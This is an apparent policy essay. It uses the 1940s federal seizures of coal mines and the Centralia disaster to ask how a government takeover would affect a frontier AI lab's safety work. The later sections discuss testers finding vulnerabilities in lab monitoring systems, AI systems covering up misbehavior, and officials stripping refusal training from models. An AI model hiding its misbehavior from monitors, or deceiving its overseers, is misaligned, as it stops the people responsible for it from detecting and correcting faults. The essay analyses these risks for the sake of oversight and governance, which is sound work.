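In May 1946, a week after the government seized the country's soft-coal mines, the miners' union won the power to make managers evacuate dangerous parts of a mine. That autumn, federal inspectors reported coal dust in one of the seized mines. The dust exploded the following March and killed 111 men.

The coal seizures are a good test of whether a government operator would put safety ahead of output.

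### The 1943 seizure

On May 1, 1943, Roosevelt tried to head off a national strike by ordering the Interior Department to take over coal mines where miners had stopped work or threatened to. The department took over most of the country's coal mines that day. According to *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), a Supreme Court case about one of the seized mines, officials made the companies' managers agree to act as government agents. They also had every mine fly the American flag and post signs reading "United States Property!", and they told miners that digging coal was a public duty.

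The Interior Department took the mines again in November 1943, April 1945 and May 1946. Each time, it named an operating manager for every mine and told him to do whatever was needed to produce and sell coal. In a later suit by the same company, *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*, the U.S. Court of Claims described this arrangement as possession "in a technical sense".

Pewee's accounts suggest that little changed underground in 1943. The company lost $36,128.96 between May and October, while the government controlled its mine. The Court of Claims attributed only $2,241.26 of that loss to government control, mainly because of a pay raise recommended by the War Labor Board. If officials had made Pewee buy safety equipment or close part of the mine, the court would probably have counted that cost too. One company's accounts are weak evidence about a whole industry, but they fit the rest of the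 record, in which the 1943 seizure was about strikes and pay.

The Supreme Court justices agreed that the government had taken Pewee's property, but they split over who should bear the losses. Justice Black and three others thought the government had become the proprietor, so it had to cover the losses just as it would have kept any profits. Justice Stanley Reed thought it owed only the losses it had caused. His vote made a five-to-four majority for awarding Pewee the $2,241.26. Chief Justice Vinson was among the four who would have awarded nothing.

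On either Black's view or Reed's, the government would probably have had to pay for the lost output if an official closed a profitable mine for repairs. The owners of a seized AI lab could make a similar claim if officials held back a profitable model for more testing.

### What the miners won in 1946

The 1946 seizure followed a strike in which the union wanted safety rules and a welfare fund as well as higher pay. Truman ordered the seizure on May 21. Eight days later Interior Secretary Julius Krug and the union's president, John L. Lewis, signed an agreement at the White House. *The Miners' Case and the Public Interest* (Wieck, 1947) reprints the agreement and parts of the safety code that followed.

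At the time, the Interior Department's Bureau of Mines could inspect coal mines but could not enforce its findings. Until 1941, its inspectors needed the owner's consent to enter a mine. The Krug-Lewis agreement created an enforcement power that Congress had never granted. The Bureau would write a safety code, and its inspectors would check that the mines followed it and report violations to the Coal Mines Administrator, the official who ran the seized mines. He could discipline or replace a manager to get violations fixed.

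The agreement also let the union local at each mine choose a safety committee, which could make its own inspections. Normally the committee could only recommend changes to management. But if it believed there was immediate danger and recommended removing everyone from an area, the manager had to comply. If the Administrator later found that a committee was misusing its authority, he could limit or cancel that authority.

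The mine owners protested the next day, complaining specifically about the mandatory code and the power of the committees.

The union deserves more of the credit for these terms than the government does. Mary van Kleeck, who wrote the introduction to Wieck's study, described the federal administrator as "a kind of chief personnel manager" for an industry that its owners still ran. In *Government and Labor*, a history thesis on the 1946 seizure, Brinley (1967) found that neither the government nor the owners understood the economic and social consequences of the union's demands. The seizure helped the miners because it let them bargain with a federal official instead of the owners, and that official badly wanted the mines open. A seized lab's researchers might also find officials easier to bargain with than their own executives, but only if they could threaten to stop work together as the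 miners had.

### How the code worked

The code took effect on July 29, after eight weeks of talks in which the owners opposed any federal code. It was a pocket-sized booklet of more than 80 pages, with detailed rules on ventilation, explosives, electricity and coal dust. Vice Admiral Ben Moreell, the first Coal Mines Administrator, wrote in a covering memo that one difficulty in drafting it was the need for "continuing maximum production consistent with reasonable safety conditions".

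The code had large exceptions. If a mine could not buy the equipment a rule required, the rule did not apply until it could. The Administrator could also suspend any rule under review to prevent "irreparable damage or great injustice". These exceptions were reasonable when equipment was scarce, but they gave a reluctant manager many ways to delay compliance.

For an ordinary violation, an inspector first told the mine's manager. If the manager did not fix it promptly, the inspector told the Bureau's director, who could investigate before passing the case to the Administrator. The manager could contest the charge, and the Administrator could hold hearings before acting. The procedure for "imminent and serious danger" was much faster. The inspector telephoned the director, the director told the Administrator, and the Administrator had to get the miners out immediately.

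Under the code, only the Administrator could enforce the rules. But Westfield (1957), in *Administration of the Federal Coal-Mine Safety Act, Calendar Year 1956*, recalls that inspectors had temporary authority to close imminently dangerous mines. The Administrator may have delegated that authority to them, or Westfield may have been describing the telephone procedure loosely. Either way, an inspector had to decide that the danger was imminent before anyone could close a mine quickly.

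Krug's department included both the Bureau of Mines and the Coal Mines Administration. He was also the government's Solid Fuels Administrator, which made him responsible for the coal supply. He therefore decided how strictly to enforce the safety code and would also have had to explain any coal shortage.

### Inspections and deaths

Between July 29, 1946, and March 25, 1947, federal inspectors carried out 1,723 inspections and found 46,521 violations, an average of 27 per inspection. They found only two mines that complied with the whole code. Lewis announced these figures at a press conference, but he took them from a letter by the Bureau's director. The figures show that managers still had not brought their mines into compliance eight months after the code took effect. They do not measure how dangerous the mines were, because the total counts minor violations together with deadly ones.

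There were too few inspections to cover the roughly 2,500 mines the government held in the spring of 1947. At least about a third of them could not have had even one inspection under the code.

The best figures on deaths come from a Bureau of Mines report, *Coal-Mine Explosions and Coal- and Metal-Mine Fires in the United States* (Harrington, Fene and Humphrey, 1948). It counts deaths from explosions in years ending June 30, so the last year almost exactly matches the period when the code was in force. The table lists these national totals alongside the dates when the government held Pewee's mine, which are a guide to when it held the others.

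| Year ending June 30 | Deaths in explosions | Federal possession |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1942 | 152 | None |
| 1943 | 152 | May and June |
| 1944 | 94 | All but about four weeks |
| 1945 | 64 | About two months |
| 1946 | 58 | From late May |
| 1947 | 154 | All year |

The year with the federal code was the worst of the six, but 111 of its 154 deaths were at Centralia, and without them it would have been the best. Explosion deaths depend so heavily on one or two disasters that neither result is strong evidence about the code's effect. The decline from 1943 to 1946 is more convincing because it lasted several years, but it started before the code existed.

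Harrington (1946), in *Federal Coal Mine Inspection*, attributes a large fall in the rate of fatal accidents to the 1941 law that let inspectors into the mines, though he was writing about his own agency's program. If he was right, inspecting and reporting alone saved lives, before anyone had to obey the inspectors.

Total deaths from all causes also don't show whether federal possession made mining safer or more dangerous overall. The Beckley Post-Herald, a West Virginia newspaper, reported Bureau totals of 968 deaths in 1946, a record low at the time, and 593 in 1949. The 1946 figure covers months of both private and federal operation, and strikes closed the mines for part of that year. By 1949 the owners had been back in charge for two years, but miners also dug much less coal that year.

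### The explosion at Centralia

The Centralia Coal Company's No. 5 mine, in southern Illinois, was dangerous long before the government took it over. In early 1946 its miners wrote to Governor Dwight Green, begging him to "please save our lives" by making the state's mining department enforce the law. They said they feared a dust explosion like the recent ones in Kentucky and West Virginia. The governor's investigators told him the complaint sounded "a good deal worse than it really is", according to newspaper reports in the United States Mine Rescue Association's *Centralia No. 5 Mine Explosion*.

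Coal dust explodes if it gets into the air and ignites. The standard protection is rock-dusting, or spreading powdered stone over the coal dust so that it cannot carry a flame. A state inspector, Driscoll Scanlan, repeatedly pressed for rock-dusting at No. 5, according to an Illinois Times article about a book on the disaster. Rock-dusting was expensive and slow, and the company did not do enough of it.

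Federal inspectors visited the mine in early November 1946, three months after the code took effect. According to Lewis's testimony to Congress, transcribed in Past Daily's *April 3, 1947*, they reported too much coal dust, too little rock dust and ventilation so poor that an instrument at one spot registered no air movement. They also reported that the company was setting off explosives while miners were still underground, which violated state law. The union's lawyer said the inspectors had told the Interior Department about the blasting.

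Federal and state inspectors reported on the mine again about a week before the explosion and recommended changes, according to a newspaper story in US Deadly Events' *1947 — Mar 25, blasting causes dust explosion, Centralia No. 5 Coal Mine*. A company officer said afterward that the company was working on the changes but could not make them all in a few days. That was a poor excuse for the dust, because the miners had complained about it a year earlier.

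On March 25, 1947, 142 men were in the mine. At 3:26 p.m., near the end of the shift, most of them were waiting at the underground trains while others set off the last explosive charges. One charge ignited the dust. Burns and the force of the blast killed 65 men, and poisonous gas killed 46 more, one of them after rescuers had brought him out.

The Bureau of Mines concluded that workers had fired the explosives in a dangerous way and that coal dust had spread the explosion. It found no rock dust in the rooms where miners were digging, or within 500 feet of the ends of the working tunnels. The explosion died out where it reached tunnels that had rock dust. According to a Bureau summary, the dust and the blasting violated both Illinois law and the federal code "under which the mine was being operated by the Coal Mines Administration".

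### Who could have closed the mine

Lewis told a Senate subcommittee that the dead men were "murdered by the criminal negligence" of Krug (Chronicle (Levin), *Murdered by Criminal Negligence*, 1947). He said Krug had the inspectors' report and the authority to act on it but had done nothing.

According to Lewis, Krug's defense was that the inspector had not reported an imminent danger. Krug's supporters added that Lewis also had copies of the reports and had not acted on them either. In an interview reported in Chronicle (Levin)'s *Inquiry Urged into Mine Disaster* (1947), Navy captain N. H. Collisson, who had replaced Moreell as Coal Mines Administrator, said he didn't have enough staff to check whether mines had fixed their violations. Managers usually got a reasonable time to make repairs, and nobody checked again until the Bureau's next inspection.

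Krug was right that the code treated imminent danger separately, but an inspector could rarely have said that an explosion was about to happen, because coal dust can lie in a mine for years before anything lights it. Lewis replied that danger was always imminent in such a mine, even if the explosion came much later. Krug also had more than four months to use the ordinary procedure, which let the Administrator replace a manager who left violations uncorrected. Collisson's shortage of staff is a better explanation for the delay, though following up on a report the department already had required no extra inspectors.

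There is no direct evidence that Krug or Collisson kept No. 5 open because the country needed coal, but the timing suggests they may have. The same month as the November inspection, Krug froze the country's soft-coal supplies, and the government went to court to stop a national miners' strike.

The union's local safety committee could also have demanded that the manager clear the dangerous areas. Wieck writes, about events after the explosion, that such committees were naturally reluctant to decide whether a mine was safe, which was a difficult technical question. Emptying a mine would probably also have cost the committee's neighbors their wages. Lewis answered that he had shut every mine for 17 days in the November strike, hoping to get better safety terms, until a court sent the men back. But the demands the union's convention had approved in October were mostly about the welfare fund,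 pay, hours and holidays, and safety could have come only under "other matters".

Illinois could have enforced its own mining law, and the company could have spread the rock dust. So at least five parties could have prevented the explosion, and each could blame another. The seizure had added two of them, the Administrator and the committee with its new power, without making clear who had to act first. A seized lab would have a similar problem if the company, the department in charge, outside evaluators and the lab's own researchers all received the same worrying test results.

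The Centralia disaster is evidence against the idea that government operation makes mines safer. It is weaker evidence that government operation makes them more dangerous, because the same company had run the same dusty mine before the seizure and the state had failed to make it change.

### The 518 mines

On April 3, nine days after the explosion, Krug closed 518 mines that employed 102,000 miners. His staff chose them from existing inspection reports, looking for poor ventilation, too little rock dust, dangerous blasting, and smoking or open lights in mines with explosive gas. He also asked the governors of 15 states to correct conditions at 162 mines outside federal control.

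McKinney (1947), writing from the Trotskyist left, asked when Krug had discovered that these mines were dangerous. McKinney argued that if Krug had known before Centralia, he should have closed them then, and if he had not, something was badly wrong with the inspections. The first criticism is fairer, because Krug's staff picked the mines from reports they already had. The code and Krug's powers were the same on April 3 as on March 24, but by April 3, 111 men were dead and Congress was asking whether federal officials were to blame.

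The closures were also easier than they looked. The union had already called a six-day stoppage in memory of the dead, so the mines were idle when Krug gave the order. They could reopen once a federal inspector had reinspected them or the local safety committee had joined in certifying that they were safe. The union refused to help Krug choose more mines to close. It said he should close every mine that broke the code, which meant nearly all of them.

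Several state mining officials disputed the federal findings. An Illinois coal owners' representative said the real problem was the six-day working week, which left no time for maintenance. If so, the country's demand for coal was making the mines more dangerous.

By late April, government lawyers told a court that coal production had been "about normal" since April 14. Many of the closed mines could have reopened, the others could have been producing more, or both. Either way, production had mostly recovered within two weeks of the government shutting a fifth of the mines it controlled, so it could probably have closed No. 5 in November without a serious loss of coal.

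### After the owners returned

When the government gave the mines back on June 30, 1947, federal inspectors lost the authority to close them. The code survived because the union had put it into a contract and could do so again. Some northern owners had been willing to negotiate on that basis since September 1946, though southern owners still opposed it. According to a student project for National History Day, the 1947 contract between the union and the owners adopted the code, and Brinley says the union won major safety concessions in that contract. The government issued a revised code in 1953, which also became part of the industry's wage agreements, according to *Administration of the Federal Coal-Mine Safety Act, 1952-61*.

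Congress responded to Centralia by creating the first federal safety standards for soft-coal mines. MSHA's *1947* (2015), from the agency that now regulates mine safety, notes that the law had no enforcement provisions and expired after a year. Inspectors could only report violations to the owner and the state. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2015) calls federal inspection in this period "extremely weak".

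In December 1951 an explosion at the Orient No. 2 mine, also in southern Illinois, killed 119 men. *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act* says that this disaster and the memory of Centralia led Congress to pass a stronger law the next year, after it had rejected earlier versions as too drastic. The 1952 law let federal inspectors order miners out of a mine in imminent danger and set penalties for owners who disobeyed, according to MSHA's *1952* (2015). Inspectors thus regained, under private ownership, much of the power they had lost when the seizure ended.

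The new law was mainly about major disasters. *House Report No. 91-563*, written in 1969 when Congress was considering a broader law, says that about 90 percent of the accidents that killed or injured miners were still covered only by state law and the safety code.

Supporters of public operation can fairly say that the 1946 seizure produced a safety code that outlasted it. But the seizure did much less to ensure that someone was able and willing to stop production. Officials had that power for eleven months and used it on a large scale only after a disaster. Congress created a lasting power to stop production without taking over the mines.

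### Coal dust and AI models

Everyone involved at Centralia knew what coal dust could do. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Preventing Fatal Explosions in Coal Mines*, which went to the printer around the beginning of 1942, describes a series of fatal explosions that followed the same pattern. Inspectors could see the dust, and the code set out what managers should do about it. The explosion stopped in some tunnels, which is evidence that the remedy worked.

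Nobody understands the hazards of advanced AI nearly as well as those of coal mining. Researchers can test a model for deception or hacking skill, but they can't measure how close it is to causing a disaster, and they have no safeguard as reliable as rock dust for stopping one from spreading. An official who received a worrying report about a model could therefore find much better reasons for doing nothing than Krug had. Experts might disagree about what the report meant, and the lab might not know how to fix the problem even if it stopped work.

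A mine full of coal dust could run for months without an accident, and each uneventful shift made the warnings look exaggerated. A model with a serious hidden fault might also work well for a long time. If officials could stop a lab only when danger was imminent, they would probably act too late, as they did at Centralia. A rule requiring specific precautions before work continued would suit both mines and labs better, but someone would first have to work out what those precautions should be for AI.

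Miners also had a stronger reason to use their power than most AI researchers would, because their own lives were at risk and leaving the mine made them safe. An AI model is more likely to harm people outside the lab, who have no safety committee there. Stopping work at the lab would not protect those people from stolen copies of the model or copies already in use.

Officials also knew what to look for after Centralia, so within nine days they could search their files and find hundreds of other mines with the same problems. After an AI disaster, officials might spend months arguing about the cause while other labs kept using the same methods.

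## Which parts of a lab's safety work could survive

Coal-mine safety depended mostly on physical precautions that an inspector could check. A frontier lab's safety work is more varied. Some of it is company policy, some depends on contracts with outsiders, some is built into models and software, and some exists only in the habits of the staff. A takeover would threaten each part differently.

### The authority to hold back a model

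In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic stopped at an earlier stage, delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Amodei said Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay. He announced it less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

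Anthropic's delay is some evidence against the claim that a company with investors and rivals cannot wait. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could tell what Anthropic gave up by delaying. One reader on LessWrong asked whether it would have spent those weeks finishing other models anyway. Another replied that if the pause were fake, someone inside the company would probably blow the whistle.

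Both decisions depended on standards the companies had set for themselves and on executives willing to apply them. After a takeover, the official in charge would decide whether to keep those standards. The closest wartime parallel is the Coal Mines Administrator, who made little use of his power to order miners out of dangerous mines until after the Centralia disaster. But he had a detailed safety code to apply, whereas a lab's leaders have to judge for themselves which test results are good enough.

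A seized mine was either open or closed, but officials running a seized lab could keep a model from the public while the government used it. A department that wanted the model's hacking ability might be quicker than a company to block its public release but slower to stop using it internally. Blocking the release would reduce the risk of criminals misusing the model, but would do much less to reduce the risk of the model deceiving the people who run it.

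### Outside evaluators

Six employees of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, began working inside Anthropic in October. They have company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

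METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower. In November it gave access to METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level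 access Altman had promised in September (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). In early December, according to EconoTimes, Apollo said that OpenAI had limited its access, and other researchers thought the limits could keep it from reaching a definite finding (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

All this access depends on contracts. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The standard wartime order let the seizing agency exercise a company's contract rights, so under a similar order an official could probably end any of these agreements that the lab itself could end. The official might only have to wait for an agreement to expire, since Transluce's six weeks would run out halfway through a seizure of median length.

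Evaluators who can only inspect and report may still be useful, if the Bureau of Mines was right that its inspectors saved lives before anyone had to obey them. But officials running a lab might see METR's staff as a security risk because, unlike the inspectors, they are not federal employees.

### Behavior trained into the model

A model trained to refuse certain requests would still refuse them on the first day of a takeover, because replacing a lab's managers does not change the model's weights. In Hallard's invented scenario, for example, Claude refuses to sort intercepted emails and phone calls for the military because it cannot rule out domestic surveillance.

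A model's refusals might not survive a takeover for long. Researchers working with openly available models have removed refusals with fairly small amounts of extra training, so an official would need only the weights, some computing power and a few willing engineers. Removing refusals safely would take far more help, because it is harder to find out what else the training changed. A model that refuses less might also deceive its users more, and the lab would need its alignment staff to check.

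General Aniline is the closest wartime case, though not a very close one. It kept selling products based on prewar German chemistry long after the Treasury had dismissed its executives. A seized lab could likewise keep using a well-behaved model after the people who trained it had left, but it would have to repeat the refusal training and testing for each new model.

### Monitoring and interpretability tools

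Labs use software to monitor their models' behavior and flag anything suspicious. Interpretability tools are meant to show what is happening inside a model. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not think these tools are reliable enough to be a primary defense.

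Outside testers have also found weaknesses. METR reported in March that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where its tester worked with someone from Redwood Research.

An official could order the lab to switch off its monitors, but he would have little reason to, because he would want to catch misbehaving agents and thieves. Neglect is a bigger danger, because the monitors need people who understand them to fix their flaws and adapt them to each new model, and those people might resign or be moved to more urgent work.

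Like rock dust, which must be spread regularly to protect a mine, the tools work only if someone maintains them. An inspector can see that rock dust is missing, but a monitor that has stopped working may look just like one running on a well-behaved model. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their misbehavior, which would make the difference even harder to see.

### Staff judgment

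The other four parts all depend on people who can recognize a problem and are willing to say so. Even if the government seized everything else at a lab, it could not order people to volunteer their doubts.

A seized lab could lose its safety staff through dismissals, resignations or reassignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, as part of its slowdown, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment. Because that was a management decision, new managers could reverse it.

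In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many of the people Anthropic has recruited chose the company because of a responsible practice it was known for. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, an official who ended such a practice would also take away some employees' reason for staying.

The closest precedent for resignations is Power Jets, but its engineers left because they lost their own projects, so it is weak evidence about who would resign over a risk to the public. The closest precedent for objecting on the job is the miners' safety committee at Centralia, which did not use its power in time. A researcher might have less to lose than a miner by speaking up, because she could find another job more easily.

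### Three kinds of takeover

The government's reason for stepping in would largely determine what happens to these five parts. In the table, confidence is high where several seizures support the same prediction or the technology leaves little doubt, and low where the prediction depends on a single case or mainly on reasoning about labs.

| Part of safety work | Government wants continuity | Lab would not remove a safeguard | Safeguards failed |
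| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holding back a model | Managers keep the power but use it less (medium) | Officials overrule managers on the disputed use (high) | Officials stop work at once, then resume under pressure (medium) |
| Outside evaluators | Agreements lapse (low) | Officials keep them away from the altered model (low) | Federal investigators replace them (low) |
| Trained behavior | Survives in existing models (high) | Disputed refusals go (high); other behavior suffers (low) | Officials demand stricter refusals (medium) |
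| Monitoring tools | Survive (medium) | Survive with fewer people to maintain them (low) | Officials expand them (medium) |
| Staff judgment | Mostly survives for some months (medium) | Alignment staff start to leave (low) | Depends on who takes charge (low) |

### When the managers stay

Suppose a lab runs out of money, and the federal government seizes it so that hospitals, banks and the armed forces do not lose access to its models. The government does not object to the lab's safety work and asks the executives to keep running the lab. Most wartime seizures had a similar aim and left the managers and their methods largely alone.

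The main threat to safety work would be pressure to stay on schedule. An executive who wanted to delay a training run by six weeks would need the support of an official whose job was to keep the lab running. She might not ask, because she would want the company back and would not want to seem obstructive. Krug's department did not want to harm miners, but it left the Centralia mine open after a bad inspection report. A seized lab would probably still stop for an obvious danger but make fewer precautionary delays like those Anthropic made in November.

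Outside evaluators might lose their role without anyone deciding to remove them. Their agreements would come up for renewal, a security officer would ask whether they had clearances, and the lab would no longer need their reports to reassure customers. But the government could also decide that it needed them, because it has few experts of its own. The AI companies had promised in an agreement with the White House to work with independent evaluators, and officials might want that promise kept. As far as the histories show, no wartime plant had private safety evaluators under contract, so the wartime seizures offer little evidence about what would happen to them.

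### When the lab refuses to remove a safeguard

If the government seized a lab because its model refused military requests, the most relevant precedents would be S. A. Woods and Montgomery Ward. Both companies lost the dispute that led to the seizure. The Navy dropped the disputed rule at Federal Shipbuilding, but a president who seized a lab to change its model would presumably write that change into the seizure order.

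The wartime pattern also suggests that officials would leave the rest of the lab's safety work alone. They would have good reason to keep many refusals, such as refusals to help someone make a biological weapon. But this prediction is the most likely to fail at a lab, because the five parts of the safety work depend on each other.

If engineers retrained the model and METR found that it now deceived users more often, the lab's alignment staff might want to hold it back. The official in charge, having just won a court fight to obtain the model, might overrule them and classify METR's report. Some of the staff, including people who maintain the monitors, might then resign because they had learned that their tests could not change a decision. A dispute about one refusal could therefore damage all five parts, although no wartime seizure provides an example of this.

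An official could limit the damage by making the altered model a separate version for a specific military use and keeping the lab's ordinary tests for everything else. That would help only if the official also let the alignment team test the altered version and took bad results seriously.

### When safeguards have failed

A government that took over a lab after a disaster would want more safety, at least at first. The best evidence is Krug's mass closure of mines after Centralia, which suggests that officials would quickly stop the lab's work and perhaps act against other labs that use similar methods. Coal production soon recovered, so pressure to restart the lab could build almost as quickly.

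If nobody understood why a model had failed, officials might let work resume without fixing the cause, or keep the lab closed without knowing what they were waiting for. They would probably expand monitoring and make models refuse more requests, because those changes are visible and quick to order. Neither would help much if the fault lay in how the lab trained its models.

Officials would probably also replace the managers, but Brewster's history suggests that this alone would not be enough. A lab's researchers might cooperate with someone who understood their work, as Admiral Bowen understood shipbuilding, particularly if the old managers had ignored their warnings. But if officials treated everyone who had worked on the failed model as a suspect, as the Treasury treated General Aniline's German-born executives, they could drive out the people best able to explain what went wrong.

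Federal investigators could demand records that a lab can now withhold from METR, and they would be good at finding the company's mistakes. If the lab failed again under federal control, they would be investigating their own government, so an independent evaluator would be more valuable than before the takeover.

### What secrecy would do

In all three takeovers, officials would want more secrecy and would have a good argument for it. Amodei said Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to gain time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, so a leading lab thought its security was not good enough for the next model. The government could add the vetting and criminal penalties that Aschenbrenner called for. Preventing theft is also safety work, because a thief would have no reason to keep the lab's safeguards.

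Outside evaluators make a lab harder to secure. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems, though METR believed they had not reached anything sensitive. A security officer who read this would want to give fewer outsiders access.

A takeover would do the most harm to the publication of safety research. Amodei's case for building frontier models rests partly on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt safety methods that Anthropic has published. If the government classified those methods, only the seized lab could use them, and outside researchers could no longer check them for mistakes.

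Commercial secrecy already limits what outside evaluators can publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". But METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI, and calls that right essential. In a classified project, readers might never learn that an evaluation had taken place or that anything was missing from it.

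Secrecy would also make it more dangerous for an employee to correct a false statement. The LessWrong reader who trusted Anthropic's pause was relying on a whistleblower to speak up if the pause was fake. An employee who reveals a company's secrets risks being fired and sued, but she risks prison if the information is classified. Federal rules forbid officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, but an outsider who cannot see the information has little chance of enforcing that ban.

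Officials could give evaluators clearances, but the vetting often takes months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Vetting would also exclude most foreign evaluators, along with the foreign researchers on the lab's own safety teams. The lab could let its uncleared staff keep studying older models whose methods were no longer secret. They would do useful research but would not see problems that appeared only in the newest models.

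A narrower policy would classify weights and training methods while leaving safety results public. These are hard to separate, because a rival who reads a detailed report of a dangerous ability learns what the model can do and sometimes how the lab achieved it. METR found that it could not describe some of Anthropic's redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners are outsiders who do useful work without publishing most of what they see, but they can do it because the law gives them authority over the bank. METR has no legal authority over Anthropic. Inside a classified lab, evaluators would need both that authority and someone independent of the lab to report to, such as a committee of Congress.

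### Terms that might preserve safety work

The War Labor Disputes Act froze working terms at seized companies. Congress could protect safety work in advance in a similar way, by forbidding an agency that seizes a lab to weaken the lab's written safety practices without the approval of an independent board.

Literally freezing existing practices would be a mistake in such a young field. Anthropic decided in the autumn that its own standard was too low for the next model, and a seizure just before that decision would have locked in the old standard. Congress could instead make existing practices a minimum that the agency may exceed. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei making a similar argument that federal AI law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" so that states can go further.

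People would still disagree about what counted as weakening a safeguard. A general could argue that a model became safer when it stopped refusing lawful orders in combat, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic suggests that some judges would take that argument seriously. The board would need its own technical experts and members whom the president could not easily dismiss. It could protect only the practices that a lab had written down before the takeover.

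Congress could also give staff a right to stop work, like the one the miners won in 1946. Researchers who disliked a military project could use that right to block a lawful policy, however. Krug's agreement addressed this problem by letting the Administrator cancel a committee's power to stop work. At a seized lab, such a clause would let the official whose project had been stopped decide whether the staff were right to stop it, so an outside board would be a better judge.

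Centralia suggests the opposite problem, that people with a right to stop work may not use it. A lab could make the decision easier by listing test results that automatically stop work and guaranteeing everyone's pay during the stoppage. The list would cover only dangers someone had thought of, so staff would still need the right to stop work over others.

A compulsory waiting period would delay the use of a new model even if no one objected to it. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. A law could require the same of a seized lab and give evaluators access during the wait. Two weeks is short compared with the four months Apollo has at OpenAI, and a president would be tempted to waive even that in a crisis. Congress could require him to notify it in writing of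 any waiver, which would at least record who had taken the risk.

Something would also have to replace the threat of lawsuits. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every regulation. A takeover would weaken that pressure because the government has sovereign immunity, which contractors can often share if they follow its precise specifications. Congress could waive the immunity for a seized lab, which would help victims. But taxpayers would pay the damages, so the threat of a lawsuit might not make the official in charge much more careful.

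The most practical measure may be a law, passed while the labs are still private, that gives outside evaluators the right to enter them. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Gyges argues that METR has too few people and is too close to Anthropic's staff, and METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. If the government ran the lab, evaluators would also need to be independent of the government, so the seizing agency could not fund them. In 1941, two years before the government first seized the coal mines, Congress gave federal inspectors the right to enter them. The inspectors still had that right after the owners got their mines back.
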